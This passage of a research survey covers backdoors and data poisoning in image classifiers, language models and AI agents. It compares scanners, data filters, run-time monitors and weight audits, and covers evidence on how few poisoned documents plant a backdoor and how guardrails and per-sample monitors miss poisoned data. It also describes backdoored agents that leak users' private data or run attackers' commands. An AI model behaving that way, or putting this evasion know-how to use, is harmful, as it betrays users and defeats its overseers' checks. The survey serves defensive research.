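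An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did about as well as the new one in six of the eight tests and reduced accuracy on clean images less. The new method did clearly better in one clean-label test, where models classified 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 71% for the older method.

### When the feature is already common

The assumption failed in one test where dirty-label samples made up 5% of the data. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the backdoor to work fully. Further samples did not strengthen it, so its measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, even though Khaddaj and colleagues calculated them using the true list of poisoned images. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99, but a defender without that list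 would not know which subset size to use.

A trigger that is already common in clean data should be even harder to detect, though Khaddaj and colleagues tested only artificial triggers. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images have some feature and an attacker adds it to 250 more. A 30% subset would still contain about 3,000 images with the feature. Reducing that number to 100 would require subsets of about 500 images, too few to train a good classifier. Even a successful search would return the 10,000 clean images along with the 250 poisoned ones, because they all contain the feature.

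### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues reported how often triggers like the tennis ball exist. They searched 54 models from trusted sources (40 image models and 14 text models) for triggers resembling those of 20 known attacks. They found 315 working triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one standard ImageNet classifier assign 94% of test images to the same wrong class. The word "tomatoes" made a sentiment classifier misjudge 90% of test reviews.

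Tao and colleagues count a trigger as a backdoor if the model is otherwise accurate, the same change alters its answer on most inputs, and a person would still classify the changed inputs as before. By this definition, planted and inherent backdoors differ only in whether someone tampered with the data or the training. The total of 315 includes some weak cases. For example, composite triggers worked 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models, but they replace half the picture with part of an image from another class, so a person might also be unsure how to classify the result.

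The triggers seem to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of CIFAR-10, and triggers found on one model worked 81% to 96% of the time on the others. But any two selections share at least 60% of the full dataset, so this is weak evidence about which property of the data is responsible.

Defences designed for planted backdoors mostly missed the inherent ones. Activation clustering failed. STRIP, set to reject 1% of clean inputs, missed at least 20% of triggered inputs on 16 of 20 ImageNet models when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class. Tao and colleagues explain that an inherent trigger consists of features the model learned normally, so it blends with the features of the images STRIP mixes in.

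### The false alarm problem

These findings are a problem for methods that scan finished models. A scanner such as Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) searches for a small trigger that changes a model's answers and reports a backdoor if it finds one. If clean models also have such triggers, the scanner will report backdoors in them too.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tested the backdoor scanner ABS on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In the second round, ABS caught 254 of 276 models with a planted polygon trigger, but it also flagged 218 of 552 clean models. Allowing it to search for larger triggers raised the number of false alarms to over 400. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, and the "trigger" ABS found looked like that symbol.

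EX-RAY takes a trigger found by a scanner and asks whether it consists of the features that normally separate the two classes. It first finds the smallest set of internal features that, when exchanged between images of the two classes, makes the model exchange its answers. It then does the same for images of the first class with and without the trigger. Each result is a mask, M₁ or M₂, with a number from 0 to 1 for every feature. EX-RAY considers the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

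sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of the two masks' sums,

where β is a threshold. Suppose M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) overlaps by 1.8 out of 1.8, so it looks natural. One with the mask (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 1) overlaps by only 0.2 out of 2.2, so it looks planted. A second check tests whether each mask can do the other's job.

| Models | Backdoored models caught: ABS → with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS → with EX-RAY |
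|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon trigger | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon trigger | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon trigger | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, image-filter trigger | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch trigger | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

On hidden test models from the same three rounds, the combined system had an AUROC of about 0.9. In round 2, it caught 72% of backdoored models and flagged 3.4% of clean ones. Even so, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in six would be correct at those rates.

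EX-RAY tests whether a feature is natural for the class in question, so it can catch some backdoors made of natural features. Liu and colleagues tried it on five CIFAR-10 models with composite backdoors and 20 clean ones. ABS flagged all 25, and EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four without missing any of the backdoored models. One trigger combined a car and an aeroplane, with "bird" as the target class. Wheels are a genuine feature, but they do not distinguish birds from other classes, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as planted.

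EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger uses features of the target class. In one TrojAI model, the two classes differed mainly in whether they had a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural and the model as clean.

Liu and colleagues treat inherent triggers as false alarms, while Tao and colleagues treat them as vulnerabilities to repair. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, conclude that natural triggers make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

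### Limits from cryptography

Even a defender who knows what clean models look like may lack the computing power to recognise a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable for this reason. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a triggered input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether such limits apply when the attacker can only poison data.

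The proofs use standard cryptographic assumptions. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems, such as finding the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid, are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Main assumptions | Does it cover poisoned data? |
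|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: a backdoor in any classifier can escape a defender who only queries it | The finished model | One-way functions exist | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: a backdoor in certain simple networks can escape a defender who sees all the weights and data | The random numbers used in training | Lattice problems are hard | No |
| Christiano and colleagues: a defender with unlimited computing power can recognise sufficiently rare triggers | The whole function, but not the choice of trigger | The trigger is random | Only if the poisoner's trigger is random too |
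| Christiano and colleagues: an efficient defender cannot always do so | The same | One-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist | No |
| Kaneko: a defender can relearn any trigger rule that poisoned labels can teach | The labels of the poisoned samples | The defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same source | Yes, for dirty-label poisoning |

The second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The trainer follows the correct procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the result from a clean network, so spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail. Checking the training data would also find nothing, because the data is clean. The theorem does not extend to networks trained throughout by gradient descent. Goldwasser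 and colleagues also suspect that poisoning would not be undetectable in this strict sense, because methods such as spectral signatures can find poisoned samples.

Christiano and colleagues describe detection as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
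4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, adding a backdoor to one function could look exactly like removing one from another, the same symmetry as with the hats.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

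max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Leaving the constant aside, if VC is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million is easy to recognise, whereas one that affects one in 1,000 may not be. The defender learns several new functions from examples labelled by the suspect one and lets them vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, the examples probably miss it, so the new functions do not learn it. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so the formula promises little for them.

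A defender can sometimes do better by following how the function computes its answer. For decision trees with random inputs, Christiano and colleagues show that checking how many branches an input passes through is enough, because a rare backdoor must be at the end of an unusually long path. A similar check can fail on logical formulas. They give a formula with a backdoor on exactly one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, in which each combination of signals a gate can receive occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate, much as a backdoor made of reused features might cause no unusual activation. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor.

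The theorem that efficient defence can fail applies to an attacker who picks the backdoored function directly, which a poisoner cannot do. Kaneko argues that if training on labelled samples can teach a model when to activate the backdoor, a defender with equivalent samples can learn the trigger rule by the same training. On this argument, a poisoner cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

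Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a learnable secret rule defined the trigger, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. For an existing attack that uses writing style as the trigger, the figures were 79% and 80%. The theorem does not help a defender find labelled examples of the trigger or cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised.

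### What extra information breaks the tie?

A defender can use a trusted reference model to see how a model without the backdoor responds to the same input. If a model trained on independent photographs also outputs "cat" for a photograph of a hat, the association probably exists in photographs generally and not just in this dataset. The photographs need to be independent because inherent triggers transfer between models trained on the same data, and planted ones might too. References also help when a defender examines weights, and Reese and colleagues report that such methods work best on smaller models with a reference set available.

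Trusted data shows how common a feature should be. Outlier detectors based on Mahalanobis distance use it to define normal activations, and EX-RAY uses it to identify which features separate two classes. But a small trusted set can miss rare natural features, which a defender could then easily mistake for planted ones. If one clean cat photograph in 1,000 includes a hat, a set of 20 has only a 2% chance of containing a photograph with a hat.

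Provenance, a record of where data and models came from, can help show whether someone planted a feature. If nearly all the hatted cats came from one account in one week, an attack is much more likely, even if every picture looks genuine. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on the origin of models, but they consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside material it uses. The record would also have to cover the training process, since Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor enters through the random numbers used in training.

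A defender can also decide which behaviours are unacceptable, whatever their origin. For example, a classifier should not label a dog as a cat because it is wearing a hat. Tao and colleagues used this approach to repair models, retraining them on triggers that the search had found. In one CIFAR-10 model, this cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Composite triggers still worked every time. For language models, the judgement depends on the use, because a sudden change to French is a fault in an English notice but correct in a language lesson.

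## How do the two kinds of check compare in access, cost and false alarms?

Trusted references, clean data and provenance records help a defender tell a planted feature from a natural one, but few defenders have all three. A laboratory that trains a model from scratch controls the data and the model. A company that offers fine-tuning receives the data from its customers, any of whom could be an attacker. A user who downloads a model's weights usually gets none of the training data. The table shows which checks each can run. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.)

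| Defender | Training data | Finished model | Requests at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that owns its data | All data-level checks | Trigger search; comparison with its own earlier checkpoints | Activation monitors |
| Company that fine-tunes on customers' data | All data-level checks, but only on the customers' data | Trigger search; comparison with the base model | Activation monitors |
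| User who downloads weights | None, unless the developer publishes the data | Trigger search; comparison with the base model, if a trusted copy exists | Activation monitors, if the user runs the model |

The fine-tuning company is well placed to compare models, because it has the model from just before training on the customer's data. The laboratory can run every check but has far more data to examine. Spectral signatures and similar methods require training the model twice, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining. Reading the data is probably cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), CodeTracer costs about a third of a dollar per case, and its language-model judge reads up to 500 files. At that rate, reading a million files would cost roughly $700 and a billion roughly $700,000, though the price depends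 on the judge and the length of the files.

The user has only the model's files to inspect. Scanning them for malware is not enough. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and doesn't execute malicious code. Microsoft's trigger scanner also needs the files, so it can't check proprietary models, according to The Hacker News. People who use a model only through an online service therefore depend on the provider's checks.

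### How much poison can a filter miss?

A data filter can miss some poisoned documents and still prevent a backdoor if too few remain to plant one. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. A larger dataset therefore gives a defender more to search without making the attack much harder.

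Suppose a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% checks a million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. It discards about 50,000 clean documents and leaves about 12 poisoned ones. Only about one in 210 discarded documents is poisoned, but the filter has probably still prevented the backdoor, because even 100 poisoned documents failed to create one in the experiments. A true positive rate of 60% would leave 100 poisoned documents.

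The required rate rises with the amount of poison. If the data contains N poisoned documents and a backdoor needs more than k of them, the filter must achieve

true positive rate ≥ 1 − k / N.

With k = 100 and N = 5,000, that is 98%. The result also depends on whether the filter can detect the poison. In Phantom Transfer, filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned samples. At that rate, at least 235 of the 250 documents would remain.

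The value of k differs between attacks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make an AI agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data. In a 4-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, although that figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts, so the rates per attempt are lower.

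Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed therefore produced a much weaker backdoor. The behaviour was more complex, and the backdoor also had to survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the pretrained model into an agent. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive such post-training. Their figure of 250 documents is well supported for simple behaviours measured right after the poisoned training, but it isn't a general minimum.

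The effect of poisoning can also rise steeply with the number of poisoned samples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on customer-service tasks with a backdoor that leaks the user's private data. Attack success was zero with 40 poisoned samples, about 1% with 80 and 97% with 100. A filter that removed 20 of those 100 samples would have almost eliminated the backdoor. On web-browsing tasks, they needed at least 225 samples for any effect, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell how many poisoned samples a filter can safely miss.

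### False alarms at run time

A run-time monitor has less room for error, because missing a single triggered request can cause harm. It also has to find much rarer events. In another invented example, one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For every 100,000 requests, it raises on average about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

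These assumptions are more favorable than most results for feature-reusing backdoors. If the scores of triggered and ordinary requests follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of triggered requests at a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues built from SAE features averaged 0.81 on its best model. On the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 14% of triggered requests at the same false positive rate.

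Keenan and colleagues suggest running a slow weight-based check after a fast monitor, which could reduce the number of false alarms. At 26 seconds per input, checking all 100,000 requests would take 30 days on one system, while checking only the 1,000 flagged ones would take about seven hours.

False alarms from the two checks also affect different people. The data filter in the first example needlessly discards 5% of the documents once, and no user notices. The monitor interrupts about 1,000 legitimate requests in every 100,000 for as long as the model is in use. If a backdoor reuses genuine features, both checks would probably flag ordinary material that uses the same features. A monitor for the French backdoor might mostly interrupt people writing French, and a filter for it might mostly remove bilingual pages.

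### Judging one item at a time

Many data filters and run-time monitors examine each training sample or request separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that such checks have a limit that a better classifier can't remove. They studied customers who misuse a fine-tuning service, but the reasoning also matters for poisoned data:

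1. A model can answer many questions in several equally ordinary ways.
2. Fine-tuning can make the choice between those ways carry hidden information.
3. Each training sample and each later answer can still be one that the original model might have given to an honest customer.
4. A detector that sees only one of them must let it through or also flag honest customers who send the same thing.

The problem is like trying to recognise a biased coin from one toss. A fair coin also lands heads, so a single heads cannot reveal the bias, but a record of 100 tosses might. In tests by Davies and colleagues, such attacks passed OpenAI's fine-tuning screening and mostly escaped stricter monitors that the researchers built.

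Checking many samples together could reveal the pattern, but there are a great many combinations to check. A dataset of 52,000 samples contains about 1.35 billion pairs, and a suspicious pattern may appear only in larger groups. Among so many combinations, some harmless ones will look suspicious by chance. Davies and colleagues warn that such audits are expensive and prone to false alarms, and they consider it impractical to examine large groups of pretraining samples together.

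Some data-level checks avoid this search. Spectral signatures, for instance, score each sample along a single direction computed from the whole group. The argument doesn't rule out such methods, but they work only if the poisoned samples stand out along that direction.

The argument also applies less directly to activation inspection. Davies and colleagues tested monitors that read text, but a fine-tuned model's activations could differ from the original's even when both models give the same answer. An activation monitor might therefore detect something that isn't visible in the text. A feature-reusing backdoor reduces this advantage if the activations for a single triggered request look like those for honest requests.

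### What can a defender do after an alarm?

A lab that finds poisoned data before training can simply discard it. If the model has already learned the backdoor, the lab has to remove the data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before training on it. CodeTracer can help find the files to remove once someone has reported a bad output. But Help Net Security points out that the unsafe coding patterns in CodeTracer's tests are also common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include such patterns.

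Continuing to train on clean data is cheaper but unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on another task. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, attack success stayed above 90% on customer-service tasks after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. It stayed at 100% on web tasks, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

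Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing customer-service tasks raised task success from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The training tasks did not contain the trigger, so training never penalised the planted behaviour. A user who downloads a backdoored model therefore can't assume that fine-tuning it on trusted data will make it safe, and usually has no earlier checkpoint to retrain from.

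Blocking suspicious requests requires no retraining, but it can also block legitimate ones. Hu and colleagues planted a file-path backdoor that worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned data as on paths in it, so a list of known bad paths would not stop it. Blocking every path of that kind would prevent legitimate tasks. Hu and colleagues instead recommend controlling what the agent does, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions.

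These controls can work whatever features the backdoor reuses, because they don't depend on recognising the trigger. They are less useful when the harm is in the text itself, such as a biased answer about a politician. Automatic judgements about actions can also fail. Boisvert and colleagues used guardrail models, which are trained to recognise unsafe content, to check their agents' observations and actions at run time. With either of the two guardrails they tested, attacks still succeeded 100% of the time on customer-service tasks and at least 84% of the time on web tasks. A firm limit on where an agent can send data doesn't rely on such a judgement.

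A defender can also edit the model's activations, for example by clamping a feature. Editing is riskiest when the model's normal behaviour needs the same feature. Permanently suppressing a French direction might stop a French backdoor, but it could also make the model worse at French. Discarding a few clean training documents affects the model's abilities much less.

### Microsoft's recommendations

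In November 2026, Microsoft published two reports on supply-chain attacks on AI agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints used after pretraining can make coding agents run malicious code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) covers the Lazarus method, in which an attacker edits a few neurons directly instead of poisoning the data.

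According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It also recommends testing for hidden triggers and using AI agents to inspect the weights for unusual changes. Measures such as minimal permissions, isolated environments for code, restricted network access and human approval for high-impact actions limit the damage if these checks fail. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

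Microsoft applies some of this advice on Foundry, its platform for AI models. The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) lists provenance checks, container scans and a restriction to trusted publishers. Microsoft is also developing automated weight analysis and cryptographic signatures that would show whether anyone had altered a model. A signature can't reveal whether the training data was poisoned before the developer signed the model.

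The advice to compare weights may also work better against Lazarus than against a feature-reusing backdoor from poisoned data. Microsoft reasons that legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while implanting neurons changes a few groups of weights a lot. Training on poisoned data is a form of fine-tuning, so its changes may be just as widespread as those from legitimate fine-tuning. The comparison could still help, but a defender would have to work out what the changes do as well as how large they are.

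In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said that Microsoft recommended using AI agents as auditors without giving operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. In the Lazarus study, one weight audit without a clean reference flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, if one downloaded model in 100 had such an edit, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Kirkwood also warned that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an edit designed to evade it.

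### Testing both checks on the same backdoor

Few studies test both kinds of check on the same feature-reusing backdoor, so there is little direct evidence about which works better. Draganov and colleagues tried many data-level checks on Phantom Transfer but did not inspect the poisoned models' activations. Researchers have examined the activations behind Gaperon's French trigger in detail, but apparently nobody has tested whether a data filter would catch the poisoned samples.

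*Malice in Agentland* comes closer to a direct comparison. Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models to screen the training data. When they inserted the poisoned samples directly, no guardrail caught more than 8% of them. One wrongly flagged 52% of the clean customer-service samples, because these often contained addresses and card numbers. The guardrails did better in one other test, where a poisoned website misled the agent collecting the data. One guardrail caught 69% of those poisoned samples with no false alarms, but it missed more than 370, and 225 had been enough to have some effect on web tasks.

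Boisvert and colleagues tested the WeightWatch method from *Watch the Weights* on models that already contained a backdoor. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags requests whose activations align unusually closely with those directions. It caught every triggered task, but also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and all clean web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the data used to define normal activity, which differed from the test tasks. For instance, the customer-service version used general tool-use conversations as its baseline, so it flagged ordinary airline tasks as unusual.

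The guardrails in this comparison were built to recognise unsafe content, not backdoors, so a specialised data-level check might do better. WeightWatch might also do better with more representative data. Boisvert and colleagues tested the two kinds of check at different stages of the supply chain. They applied the data screening to poisoned samples, but applied WeightWatch to models that had since received clean fine-tuning. They did not measure whether the backdoors reused the models' existing features.
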